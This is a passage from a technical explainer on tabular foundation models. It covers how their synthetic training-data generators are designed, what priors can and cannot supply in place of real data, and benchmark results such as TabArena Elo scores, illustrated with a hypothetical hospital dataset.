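This speed made it practical to check which conclusions about alligator diets depended on the assumptions. Parnell and colleagues fitted the data 3,600 times under different assumptions in 62 minutes, whereas MixSIAR would have needed about 190 days.

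Training the networks took 320 GPU hours, about as many processor hours as 250 MixSIAR fits of the alligator data at 77 minutes each. It used as much energy as about 8,400 fits, based on the study's assumption of 350 watts for a GPU and about 10 for a processor core. Few studies require that many fits, so the networks will save energy only if other ecologists use them too.

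## How the simulated datasets are made

A PFN's assumptions about real tables all come from its generator. If the generator produces mostly smooth relationships, the network needs strong evidence before it forecasts a sudden jump in risk at age 65, and a hospital's 200 records may not provide it.

Most table generators use a structural causal model, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables influence which. The program computes each node from its parents (the nodes with arrows pointing to it) and adds noise. Two columns may therefore rise together because one influences the other or because both depend on a third variable, as often happens in real tables.

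### A table made from three nodes

Suppose the program draws three nodes, A, B and C, with arrows from A to B, from A to C and from B to C. A has no parents, so its values are pure noise. The program picks a random function for each of the other two nodes, such as B = |A| + noise and C = A + B + noise.

| Row | A | B = absolute value of A + noise | C = A + B + noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 2.3 |
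| 2 | −2 | 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 | −2 + 1.9 − 0.2 = −0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 | 3 + 2.6 + 0.3 = 5.9 |

Next, the program chooses A and C as the input columns and B as the answer. It turns B into a category by labeling values above 1.5 "yes" and the rest "no", so only rows 2 and 4 are "yes". It also deletes C in row 3 to imitate a missing measurement. C is partly an effect of the answer, just as a laboratory result can be an effect of the disease a hospital wants to predict.

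The network is given the answers for the first three rows and has to predict the fourth, but more than one rule fits those rows. "Yes" might go with low values of A, which would make row 4 a "no". It might also go with high values of C − A, which is 1.3 in row 1 and 1.7 in row 2. In row 4, C − A is 2.9, so this rule gives "yes", the correct answer. Three rows are not enough to show which rule is right, so the best prediction depends on how often the generator produces tables that follow each rule.

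### A working generator

Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, describe a tabular foundation model and publish the code of its generator, which follows the same steps on a larger scale. Each graph has between 2 and 32 nodes. For any two nodes i and j, with i earlier in the order, the program draws an arrow from i to j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + sᵢ + rⱼ)))

The number g sets how dense the whole graph is, sᵢ sets how likely node i is to have outgoing arrows, and rⱼ sets how likely node j is to have incoming ones. All three come from a Cauchy distribution, which yields extreme values far more often than a bell curve does, so some graphs are almost empty and others almost complete. According to Qu and colleagues, the January 2025 version of TabPFN learned only from tree-shaped graphs. That would rule out the three-node example above, where A reaches C by two routes.

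The functions come in eight types, including small random neural networks, sets of decision trees (which split the data by thresholds, such as "older than 65"), smooth curves from Gaussian processes, and straight-line and quadratic formulas. For each row, every node holds a list of numbers instead of a single number, and only part of the list goes into the table. The hidden part still influences the answer, so it acts like noise for the network being trained. When Qu and colleagues added explicit noise as well, accuracy hardly changed.

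To make a categorical column, the program can convert a node's numbers x into probabilities with the formula softmax(ax + b) and draw a category for each row. A large a separates the categories cleanly. Unequal values of b create class imbalance by making some categories rare. If b is 3 higher for one category than for another, the first is about 20 times as common when x makes neither more likely.

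Finally, the program quickly fits a set of decision trees to each classification or regression table and discards the table if the trees cannot reliably beat a constant guess. In the first stage of training, this removed roughly 35% of classification tables and 25% of regression tables. The filtering speeds up training but also changes the prior. Nearly all the remaining tables contain something to predict, so the network may be too likely to find a pattern in a hospital table that has none.

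The TabICLv2 simulations had no missing values, and Qu and colleagues suggest that adding them might help. In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) argue that standard generators produce tables that are too tidy. Their program deletes some values at random, as when a blood sample is lost. It deletes others depending on another column, as when doctors order a test less often for young patients, or depending on the value itself, as when heavy drinkers leave a question about alcohol blank. The program also creates columns that predict the answer well in the visible rows but poorly, or in the opposite direction, in the hidden ones. It makes these irregularities more common as training proceeds, so that the network can learn simpler patterns first.

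Bouadi and colleagues changed only the generator, keeping the network, training method and compute fixed. They report substantial gains in accuracy on real tables, mostly on irregular ones. More varied functions and more realistic flaws each contributed, and neither could replace the other.

### The Mitra-v2 recipe

Amazon's Mitra-v2, released in September 2026, combines several generators. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitra-v2 Technical Report*, give the probabilities with which the program picks one for each new table:

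| Generator | Probability |
|---|---|
| Basic structural causal model | 35% |
| Hybrid structural causal model | 35% |
| Single decision tree | 6% |
| ExtraTrees (many trees with random thresholds) | 6% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 6% |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 6% |
| Random forest sampled directly | 6% |

The hybrid model, which Tao and colleagues adapted from Bouadi and colleagues, mixes several kinds of function within one table. This might suit hospital data in which blood values change smoothly with age while treatment follows fixed thresholds. Each hybrid graph has three to seven nodes. Every node after the first has the previous node as a parent, and each earlier node becomes an additional parent with probability 0.4. A five-node graph therefore has four certain arrows and six possible ones, or 6.4 arrows on average.

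The program randomly assigns each of these nodes a function, such as a neural network, a set of trees, a Gaussian process or a formula in which values depend on earlier ones. If a node has several parents, the program combines the function's result with a direct contribution from each parent, for example by averaging, multiplying or taking the largest value. It then selects columns from all the nodes, often by a method that favours columns that differ from one another. For classification, it divides the chosen answer into up to ten classes.

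Each training table has 160 to 5,120 rows with visible answers, 1,280 rows with hidden answers, and 1 to 50 input columns. The first Mitra was trained on tables with at most 512 rows with visible answers and 16 columns. The classification network has about 76 million weights and trained for roughly 14,000 steps on 2,048 tables each, or 28.7 million tables in total. The version for numerical answers trained for another 3,000 steps.

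Tao and colleagues chose the probabilities by hand and found that varying them changed accuracy little. One plausible reason is that there are so many tables that even a generator with a 6% share contributes about 1.7 million. Another is that doubling the share of one kind of table only roughly doubles its prior odds, while a few hundred informative rows can shift the odds by far more. Removing a kind of table altogether could affect accuracy more, because the network would then have no training on it.

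Tao and colleagues also tried to make the simulated tables more realistic. Columns in real tables tend to be more strongly correlated than those in the simulations, so they continued training the network on tables with stronger correlations. Its accuracy fell across the real tables with numerical answers. The network had already been trained when they made this change, and using such tables from the start might have produced a different result.

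It is unknown how much of Mitra-v2's improvement over its predecessor comes from the generators, because Tao and colleagues changed the table sizes, the generators and the training method at once. They concede that their experiments do not separate the effects.

### What changing the generator does

The TabICLv2 experiments do isolate the generator. The two recipes differ in several ways:

| | Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
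|---|---|---|
| Simulated tables for classification | 28.7 million | about 35 million |
| Rows per table, including hidden answers | 1,440 to 6,400 | 1,024 at first, up to 60,000 at the end |
| Most input columns | 50 | 100 |
| Nodes per graph | 3 to 7 in the hybrid model | 2 to 32 |
| Weights in the network | about 76 million | about 28 million |
| Generator code | not released | released |

Qu and colleagues trained variants of their network with one component changed each time and scored them on 60 real tables. Performance fell most when they replaced the generator with the one from the previous version, TabICL. The new network then performed worse than the old TabICL, and its error on the real tables rose during the second half of training. When they trained the old network on tables from the new generator, it matched its earlier performance but did not improve, so more varied tables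 seem to help only a network that can make use of the variety.

This is consistent with the small effect of reweighting in Mitra-v2, because replacing the whole generator can change which tables it is possible to produce. The experiment does not show which of the new generator's many features mattered, and Qu and colleagues considered finer tests impractical.

*Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* (Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven sources of training tables by training the same small network on each. Nine were published generators, run with their default settings. The other two used real tables from OpenML, after duplicates of the test tables were removed. One kept each table's original answer column, and the other used a randomly chosen column as the answer.

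Each source supplied 250,000 tables with up to 512 rows and 16 columns. Türkmen and colleagues tested the eleven resulting networks on 16 classification tables from TabArena, a maintained benchmark of 51 real tables. They measured accuracy by AUC, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability that the network ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

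| Source of training tables | Mean AUC | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, neural networks and trees | 0.865 | 2.69 |
| TICL, neural networks and Gaussian processes | 0.866 | 2.94 |
| TabICL, neural networks only | 0.864 | 3.50 |
| TabPFN version 1, mixture | 0.857 | 5.50 |
| TabForestPFN, decision trees | 0.855 | 5.50 |
| TabPFN version 1, neural networks only | 0.852 | 6.00 |
| TabICL, trees only | 0.836 | 6.88 |
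| TabForestPFN, nearest neighbours | 0.846 | 7.00 |
| Real tables, random answer column | 0.844 | 7.31 |
| TabForestPFN, random projections | 0.833 | 8.50 |
| Real tables, original answer column | 0.781 | 10.19 |

The top three generators are too close to rank. TabForestPFN's decision-tree generator had an average rank of only 5.5 but came first on four of the 16 tables, which supports combining different generators, as Mitra-v2 does. The two real sources used the same collection of tables, but choosing the answer column at random raised the mean AUC from 0.781 to 0.844, probably because each table then provides a variety of prediction problems instead of one.

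A source's resemblance to real data did not reliably predict its usefulness. Türkmen and colleagues described each source by statistics such as class balance, the correlation between columns and the share of columns with few distinct values. The neural-network version of the TabPFN generator was among the closest to the real tables but ranked in the middle in usefulness. The nearest-neighbour generator was among the least similar, yet its mean AUC was only 0.006 lower. These statistics may not capture important properties such as complicated interactions between columns.

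In a separate test, the shape of the tables also affected accuracy, which usually fell when the generator added columns without adding rows. Of the four shapes tested, tables with 500 rows and 10 columns worked best, and their ratio of columns to rows was the closest to that of the test tables.

These results come from one small network trained only on classification tables. Qu and colleagues found that a generator's value depends on the network, so the ranking could change for a larger network. The comparison also omits several of the newest generators, including Mitra-v2's.

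### Real data behind the design

Developers judge a generator by how well a network trained on its output predicts real tables. Real data therefore influences the choice of generator, even though developers often describe these networks as trained without it. Hollmann and colleagues openly used real tables this way in their random search over generator settings. In other work, the influence is less direct.

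*TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model trained entirely on tables from structural causal models. Kong and colleagues vary the table shape, the share of categorical columns, the missing entries and the class balance to match the variation in real datasets. They say one benefit is that this keeps the TabArena tables, which they use to test the model, "inside the support of the pretraining distribution", meaning that the simulations cover those tables.

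For *TabPFN-3* (2026), Prior Labs made several changes to the generator to address known weaknesses or reflect the structure of real data. An earlier version had struggled with rapid oscillations, so the company improved the functions that produce them. It also added spatial relationships, for tables that contain longitude and latitude, and changes over time, because real tables often hold past data used to predict the future.

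Qu and colleagues relied less on this kind of feedback. They developed most of their generator without experiments, partly because repeated testing could fit it too closely to the validation tables. But they, too, drew on real data. Many real tables have several categorical columns with the same number of categories, so their generator makes this more likely. They also used real tables to compare variants of the network.

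Choosing the best of 1,000 generators conveys at most 10 bits of information about the development tables, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The 200 yes-or-no outcomes in our hospital's table can contain up to 200 bits. So this choice cannot pass on many individual answers, and the claim that such networks have not memorised the test data largely holds. But 10 bits are enough to settle ten yes-or-no design choices, such as whether to include trees or allow wider tables, so a generator can end up suited to the kinds of tables in a benchmark without containing any of their rows.

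Benchmark results may then overstate accuracy on tables of other kinds. Of the 300 real tables in the TALENT benchmark, 26 were used to develop TabPFN version 2 or TabICLv2, so Prior Labs and Tao and colleagues both exclude them from their main TALENT results. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that Mitra-v2 "was developed against" TabArena's protocol and treat TALENT as an independent check. Mitra-v2 remained among the leading models on TALENT, which suggests that its results do not depend on TabArena alone. Still, public benchmarks resemble one another, and a hospital's unpublished records would be a stricter test.

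This indirect use of real data is not a serious drawback for the hospital. The development tables are public and come from other tasks, so choosing a generator uses none of the hospital's 200 records. The objection does apply to the stronger claim that simulation needs no real data, because nobody has shown that a generator designed without knowledge of real tables would work as well.

Outsiders can examine only some of these choices. The TabICLv2 generator's code is public. Amazon released Mitra-v2's weights and described its recipe, but did not release the generators or their configurations. Prior Labs gives only an outline of the TabPFN-3 generator. The TabPFN version 2 generator is also unpublished, so Qu and colleagues could not test their network with it. Without the generator, outsiders cannot check whether the hospital's kind of table lies within a model's prior, though they can still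 measure how well the model predicts.

### Adjusting the generator automatically

Developers can let the training process change a generator's probabilities instead of setting them by hand. In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025) shift the generator during training towards tables that are difficult for the network. They applied the method to TabPFN version 2 and report a gain of up to 6% in mean normalised AUC, using fewer than 100,000 additional tables.

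*RAD-TFM* (2026) identifies challenging tables with a measure called the optimality gap. High error alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because a table whose answers are pure noise has a high error that no training can reduce. The method also uses real tables from a chosen field, such as medicine, to keep the generator from drifting towards unrealistic ones. The paper reports a gain of up to 10.8 percentage points over the strongest alternative, again with fewer than 100,000 additional tables, less than 0.1% of TabPFN's original training data.

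Both figures are best cases, and normalised scores can make small differences look large. Türkmen and colleagues score the worst source on each test table as 0 and the best as 1. On that scale, the first and fourth rows of their results differ by 0.15, although their mean AUCs differ by only 0.008.

If emphasising difficult tables makes them ten times as common in training, the network will forecast as though they were ten times as common in the world. This may protect the hospital from poor forecasts if its data is unusual, but make forecasts slightly worse if its data is ordinary.

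*RAD-TFM* attributes its gains to "synthetic data alone", although real tables steer its generator. Its method is a step towards learning the generator from data and makes the indirect influence of real tables explicit. Both methods adjust the settings of an existing generator rather than writing a new one, so they can make rare kinds of table more common but cannot add new kinds.

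## What assumptions can and cannot supply in place of data

A generator's assumptions can do some of the work of data. For a coin, the exchange rate is exact. A common family of priors for a coin's chance of heads is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). After h heads in n tosses, it forecasts heads on the next toss with probability

(a + h) / (a + b + n)

The prior is therefore equivalent to a + b earlier tosses, of which a landed on heads. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior used earlier. Beta(16, 4) is equivalent to 16 heads in 20 tosses, and Beta(20, 20) to 20 heads in 40.

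Suppose the coin's true chance of heads is 0.8. The table below shows the forecast from each prior if exactly 80% of the tosses land on heads, and the typical (root-mean-square) error over all possible results.

| Prior | Forecast after 8 heads in 10 | Typical error after 10 tosses | Forecast after 800 heads in 1,000 | Typical error after 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (share of heads so far) | 0.80 | 0.126 | 0.80 | 0.013 |
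| Beta(16, 4) | 0.80 | 0.042 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| Uniform | 0.75 | 0.117 | 0.80 | 0.013 |
| Beta(20, 20) | 0.56 | 0.241 | 0.79 | 0.017 |

A prior, whether good or wrong, affects the error most when data is scarce. After 10 tosses, the good prior cuts the typical error to a third of what it would be without a prior, and the wrong prior nearly doubles it. After 1,000 tosses, the good prior reduces the error by only 2%, while the wrong one still increases it by about a third.

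Without a prior, matching the accuracy that Beta(16, 4) reaches with 10 tosses would take 90 tosses. The prior replaces 80 tosses here, rather than 20, because it is centred exactly on the true rate, and 20 real tosses rarely give exactly that rate. Averaged over many coins whose rates follow Beta(16, 4), the prior reduces squared error by exactly as much as 20 extra tosses per coin would.

Priors for tables work in a similar way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes how a prior centred on zero pulls an estimated slope towards zero. The pull is stronger when the outcomes are noisy and weaker when the prior allows a wide range of slopes. In the simplest case, with one input column scaled to a variance of 1, the prior has the same effect as adding σ²/τ² rows that show no relationship between the input and the outcome, where σ² is the variance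 of the noise and τ² is the variance of slopes under the prior. If that ratio is 40, a hospital with 200 records will estimate a slope one sixth too small on average.

A prior can be designed to limit the harm when it is wrong. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that in-context learning is slower the further the true task lies from the bulk of the prior, and that priors with heavier tails, which give unusual tasks more probability, speed it up. For example, suppose a prior for a coin's chance of heads mixes 90% Beta(20, 20) with 10% uniform. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, the mixture forecasts 0.59, only slightly better than the 0.56 from Beta(20, 20) alone. After 80 heads in 100, the mixture forecasts 0.78, while Beta(20, 20) alone forecasts 0.71. Combining several kinds of generator, as Mitra-v2 does, offers similar protection, but a hospital with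 very few records may not have enough data to benefit.

### Errors that more records remove

The wrong coin prior loses its influence because an exact Bayesian forecast eventually follows the data. A PFN only approximates such forecasts, and it may receive tables larger than any it was trained on. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) therefore treats the trained network as a fixed formula that turns a table into a forecast, and splits its error into variance and bias. Variance measures how much the forecast would change if the hospital had treated a different 200 patients. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average forecast over all such groups.

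Variance shrinks as the table grows because attention takes weighted averages, so a single patient has little influence in a large table. For a one-layer transformer, Nagler proved that the variance falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of rows. This holds for any network weights, so it doesn't depend on pre-training.

Collecting more data does not necessarily reduce bias. Suppose the risk of a complication is 10% below the age of 65 and 30% from 65 onwards. A simple method forecasts the risk of a 66-year-old by averaging over patients aged 61 to 71. With equal numbers of patients at each age, the forecast approaches 23% as the hospital collects more records, rather than the true 30%. To reach 30%, the method has to narrow the age range as the number of records grows.

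Nagler proved that if a predictor's bias vanishes across a wide variety of tasks, then in the limit its forecast for a patient can depend only on records very close to that patient. But a transformer's attention gives similar records more weight without ever completely ignoring the others, so the transformer's bias tends to settle at a level that depends on its pre-training.

To test this, Nagler ran the 2022 version of TabPFN, which had trained on tables of up to about 1,000 rows, on 500 simulated datasets with five input columns. The variance fell in proportion to 1/n, but the bias stopped falling once the tables had about 1,000 rows. When Nagler gave the network only the rows nearest to each new case, the bias kept falling beyond 1,000 rows, though the variance was slightly higher. This fix is of little use to our hospital because, with 200 records and five columns, Nagler's rule would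 keep only 11 patients for each new case.

Training on larger tables may also help. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of the TabICLv2 network on increasingly large tables in three stages, as in the original recipe. Between the first and last stages, the average network's log score improved by 6% on real tables with more than 10,240 rows, more than it did on smaller tables. This fits Nagler's analysis, although the later stages also added compute.

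### Outside the range of the generator

More data cannot correct a prior that gives the truth a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's prior probability by how well it fits the data, so a probability that starts at zero stays there. Suppose a generator draws coins whose probability of heads is spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, but the real coin's is 0.8. The exact Bayesian forecast is 0.53 after 8 heads in 10 tosses and 0.60 after 800 in 1,000, and it never exceeds 0.60. Nagler gives general conditions under which the forecast approaches, as data accumulates, the explanation in the prior's support that is closest to the truth in KL divergence. For this coin, the remaining error adds an average of 0.09 to the loss per toss. If the support is wide, the closest explanation may be good enough that the error hardly matters.

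A network trained on this generator might do better than exact Bayesian inference, but only on some data. About one simulated coin in 55 lands on heads 8 times in 10, so training moves the network's estimate for that result towards 0.53. Hardly any simulated coin would land on heads 800 times in 1,000, so for that result the network applies whatever formula it learned from more ordinary coins. If that formula resembles the share of heads, its estimate will be about 0.8, which happens to be right.

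*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) examined when transformers are likely to handle tasks unlike those they were trained on. The transformers learned to predict from examples that follow a linear rule, which can be pictured as an arrow. In pre-training, every arrow lay within a set angle of one fixed direction, and an angle of 180° would include all directions. When the angle was below about 120°, the transformers handled new rules within that range but failed outside it. Above about 120°, they handled rules in every direction, including those missing from training. A plausible reason is that, with enough variety, a general method such as least squares is easier to learn than one that works only within the range.

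Experiments by Raventós and colleagues, which Hülskamp and colleagues review, support the same conclusion. Transformers trained on a few linear rules predicted as if no others existed, while those trained on enough different rules predicted as if any linear rule were possible. Both experiments used simple linear rules, so they don't show how varied a table generator must be.

Hülskamp and colleagues separate the errors that a PFN makes on real tasks into three kinds:

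| Part of the error | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Context error | The table has too few rows to reveal the rule | More real rows |
| Prior error | Real tasks differ from simulated ones | A better generator |
| Amortisation error | The network falls short of exact Bayesian prediction | More pre-training, a larger network or an average of several networks |

Pre-training directly controls only the amortisation error. To measure it, Hülskamp and colleagues kept TabICL's method of producing input columns but generated the answers with a small random neural network, so that a long MCMC run could compute a nearly exact Bayesian forecast. The PFN came very close to that forecast, and the remaining gap was concentrated in a small share of cases. If the same is true of full-scale generators, most of the remaining error on real tables comes from limited data and imperfect assumptions,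 which more simulated tables from the same generator cannot fix.

Prior error is hard to measure because nobody knows the true distribution of real tasks. Disagreement between networks gives a partial warning of it. Hülskamp and colleagues compared the forecasts of their eight networks on 30 real tables within the generator's size limits and on 38 tables that exceeded those limits or involved a shift, such as from past to future data. The typical disagreement was about four times as large on the second group. A hospital could run this check on new patients before knowing their outcomes. But networks trained on the same generator can agree on a wrong forecast, because they all miss what the generator leaves out.

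### Facts that simulation cannot contain

Suppose the hospital wants to know how well a new drug prevents complications. Of its 200 patients, 100 took the drug. Complications occurred in 20 of those patients and in 30 of the 100 who did not take it. The estimated benefit is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 6 points, so the drug might have no effect. Simulating millions of trials with a program written without any knowledge of this drug will not show how well the drug works.

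Information theory states this limit as the data processing inequality. Let W be the quantity of interest, here the drug's true effect. Let X be everything that went into writing the generator, and Y the simulated tables that come out. The mutual information I(X; W) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. If Y depends on W only through X, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

This is because someone who already knows X learns nothing more about W from Y. X and Y together therefore contain only I(X; W), and Y alone cannot contain more than both together. If the programmers' knowledge has no bearing on this drug, I(X; W) is zero, and the simulated tables contain no information about the drug, whether there are a thousand or 130 million. Training computes the network's weights from those tables, so the weights contain none either. All the information about W in the final forecast must then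 come from the hospital's 200 records. Pre-training can help the network use more of that information but cannot add to it.

Knowledge about drugs in general can still sharpen the estimate. If the benefits of comparable drugs average zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, a Bayesian estimate for this drug is 4 points with an uncertainty of 4, instead of 10 with an uncertainty of 6. But this assumption would produce the same estimate for any other drug with the same trial results, and it would badly understate the benefit of an exceptional one. The assumption itself usually comes from earlier trials with real patients.

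Adding simulated records directly to the real ones does not overcome the limit. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* describes an analysis showing that when models are trained on such mixtures, a mismatch between the simulated and real data causes an error that persists unless the developer discards essentially all the simulated data.

### What computation can add

Taken alone, the data processing inequality seems to rule out gains from computation that do occur. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with only the rules and no human games, and became stronger than any human player. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms they already know. By the usual measures, neither process creates much information, because the result follows from a short description of the starting point.

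Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that these measures mislead because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out every consequence of the rules of chess immediately. For anyone else, knowing the rules is very different from knowing how to win. They propose a measure that takes this into account. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit, take the one that minimises

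|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with limited time can learn from it. The second measures what looks random to that observer. Random noise has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as any longer one could.

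Finzi and colleagues simulated rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a rule updated each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps under three different rules. With the first rule, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With the second, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from randomness. With the third, they kept improving throughout training. The three simulation programs were almost identical and used the same compute, so using a lot of compute on simulation does not guarantee that a model can learn anything from the data.

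In another experiment, a generator picked random probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which, then drew a sequence of 512 symbols. The models were given the sequence and only some of the probabilities, and they learned to estimate the rest from the sequence, although the generator itself does no estimation. A table generator likewise turns a rule into a table, and a PFN has to learn the much harder reverse step, from a table to a forecast. A network can therefore learn something from simulated tables that nobody wrote into the generator. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point that a risk model that has not seen a simulator's code can learn from the market crises it simulates. A model that already has the code may have much less to learn from them.

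This reply works when the answer already follows from known rules, as in chess, mathematics and drawing conclusions from a table. The drug's effect does not follow from a generator that contains no information about the drug, so the reply does not help there. Some scientific simulators fall in between. If a simulator encodes enough real physiology, the drug's effect may be partly implicit in it, and computation can reveal that part. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, which may have no bearing on a particular task.

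### The no-free-lunch theorem

A more general objection is that no prior can be better than any other. Suppose a hospital records three yes-or-no facts about each patient, which makes eight kinds of patient, and that a yes-or-no outcome depends only on the kind. The hospital has seen six kinds and must forecast the outcome for the other two. The two outcomes can combine in four ways. If all four are equally likely, every method gets one of the two forecasts right on average, however it uses the six known cases. No-free-lunch theorems extend this result to learning in general. When all possible problems are weighted equally, no method does better on average than any other on cases it has not seen.

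The equal weighting is itself a prior, and a strange one. It treats every outcome as a separate toss of a fair coin, so past outcomes give no information about future ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) examines this assumption using compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Of all possible columns of 200 yes-or-no outcomes, at most about one in a thousand can be shortened by even 10 bits. Real datasets are usually far more compressible. If a simple rule based on age and blood pressure gets 180 of the 200 outcomes right, the hospital can store the column as the rule plus about 94 bits that identify the exceptions. A column this compressible would almost never occur under the theorem's assumption.

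The theorem therefore does not rule out priors that match the real world. A generator that favours simple rules helps on tables with simple patterns and hurts on tables without them, which is worthwhile if hospitals mostly have the first kind. The paper also found that neural networks are biased towards data of low complexity. Even in networks designed for images, this bias is useful on tables, which suggests some assumptions carry over between very different fields.

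But compressibility is a weak requirement. Many different generators produce compressible tables, including some where patients' risk rises smoothly with age and others where it jumps at 65. The theorem rules out a generator that is best for every possible table, and only evidence from real tables can show which generator suits hospitals.

### What the arguments predict

If these arguments are right, measurements on real tasks should show the following:

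1. Simulated pre-training should help most on small tables, and its advantage should shrink as real rows accumulate. Results should also vary most on small tables, because a poorly matched prior does most harm there.
2. Poor results should cluster in kinds of table that the generator rarely or never produces. A more varied generator should improve them more than extra tables from the old one.
3. On tables much larger than those in pre-training, accuracy should improve more slowly, unless developers train on larger tables or restrict the network to nearby rows.
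4. With a fixed generator, extra compute should bring diminishing gains and eventually reach a loss floor. Improving the generator or adding real rows should lower that floor.
5. Where success depends on particular facts, such as what is already known about a drug, models trained on real data that contains those facts should have an advantage that more simulation cannot remove.

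## Results on real tasks with little data

Most developers of tabular foundation models test them on TabArena. According to Prior Labs, its creators picked the 51 tables from 1,053 candidates to represent practical use. Each method receives some of a table's rows with their answers and predicts the answers for the rest. The answers are categories in 38 tables and numbers in 13. Tao and colleagues explain that TabArena repeats this test with different divisions of the rows, more often for smaller tables, for a total of 816 tests.

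TabArena ranks the methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. It records which method in each pair had the lower error on each test and fits a rating to every method. If two methods have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win a share of tests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of the tests, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1,000. The ratings don't depend on the size of each win, so a method that is always slightly better can be hundreds of points ahead.

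A second measure, improvability, accounts for the size of the differences. Suppose a method has an error of 0.20 on a table where the best method has 0.18. Switching to the best method would reduce the error by 10%. Improvability is the average of this figure over all tables, so lower is better. Like Elo, it depends on which methods are compared. TabPFN-3 has an improvability of 10.4% in the comparison by Tao and colleagues, but 11.8% in a later one that added several strong new methods, even though its predictions were the same.

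The benchmark is not fully independent of the developers. Of the seven people who wrote the TabArena paper, four also worked on TabPFN-3 and a fifth worked on TabICLv2. However, competitors such as Google and Amazon use the same tables and scoring.

### Scores in late 2026

The table below shows eleven of the 43 methods that Tao and colleagues compared in September 2026. AutoGluon is a program that fits many models to a data table and combines them, and here it had a limit of four hours. RealMLP is a neural network trained from scratch on each data table, and LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost are versions of gradient-boosted trees. For these four, "tuned" means that TabArena tried many settings and combined the resulting models.

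| Method | How it handles a new table | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon 1.6, noncommercial | Fits and combines many models | 1,793 | 7.4% |
| Mitra-v2 (Amazon) | Pre-trained, then trained further on the table | 1,775 | 7.1% |
| TabFM (Google) | Pre-trained, weights unchanged | 1,774 | 5.3% |
| EXAONE Tabular (LG) | Pre-trained, weights unchanged | 1,749 | 8.3% |
| AutoGluon 1.6, extreme | Fits and combines many models | 1,742 | 8.1% |
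| TabPFN-3 (Prior Labs) | Pre-trained, weights unchanged | 1,638 | 10.4% |
| TabICLv2 (Inria) | Pre-trained, weights unchanged | 1,569 | 11.3% |
| RealMLP, tuned | Fitted from scratch | 1,477 | 13.9% |
| LightGBM, tuned | Fitted from scratch | 1,404 | 16.0% |
| CatBoost, tuned | Fitted from scratch | 1,394 | 15.6% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Fitted from scratch | 1,352 | 16.7% |

The top five are effectively tied, because the uncertainty in each rating is larger than the gaps between the ratings. All five pre-trained networks are rated well above the tuned trees. Recent versions of AutoGluon can include pre-trained networks, so its high rating is not evidence against pre-training. According to Prior Labs, version 1.5 used TabPFN version 2 as one of its models.

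Two newer networks score higher still. *LimiX-2* (2026), from the company Stable AI and Tsinghua University, reports an Elo of 1,963, which is 191 points above TabFM, and an improvability of 3.6%. The network was trained only on simulated tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a lead of 84 points over TabFM and 130 over the extreme version of AutoGluon 1.6. Neither report tests the other's network. Their leads over TabFM suggest that LimiX-2 is stronger on TabArena, but gaps from different comparisons are only roughly comparable. Both teams tested their own product. SAP (2026), which owns Prior Labs, announced TabPFN-3.5 to its customers the day after the report's date.

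Large Elo gaps can correspond to small differences in error. Mitra-v2 is 128 Elo points ahead of TabPFN-3 on the classification tables and has the lower error on 31 of the 38, but its error on the median table is only 2.1% lower. If TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.800 on the hospital's data, a 2.1% lower error would give Mitra-v2 an AUC of 0.804.

TabFM leads tuned CatBoost by 379 points, so it should win about 90% of the tests. Their improvability figures imply that TabFM's error is roughly 11% lower. For the hospital, that would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.82. In 1,000 pairs of patients where only one has a complication, the network would give that patient the higher risk in about 820 pairs instead of 800. This gain is useful but much smaller than a 90% win rate suggests.

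### Extra computation for each table

TabFM, EXAONE Tabular, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 can make predictions in a single forward pass, processing the table once, although their default settings may average several passes over reshuffled copies.

By default, Mitra-v2 also fine-tunes eight copies of its network, adjusting their weights further using the new table's rows, and then averages their forecasts. This takes about nine minutes for a typical TabArena table, compared with seconds for EXAONE Tabular and two to three minutes for TabFM. Mitra-v2's rating therefore reflects both pre-training and fitting to each table. The hospital can spare nine minutes, so this matters mainly for judging how much pre-training achieves by itself.

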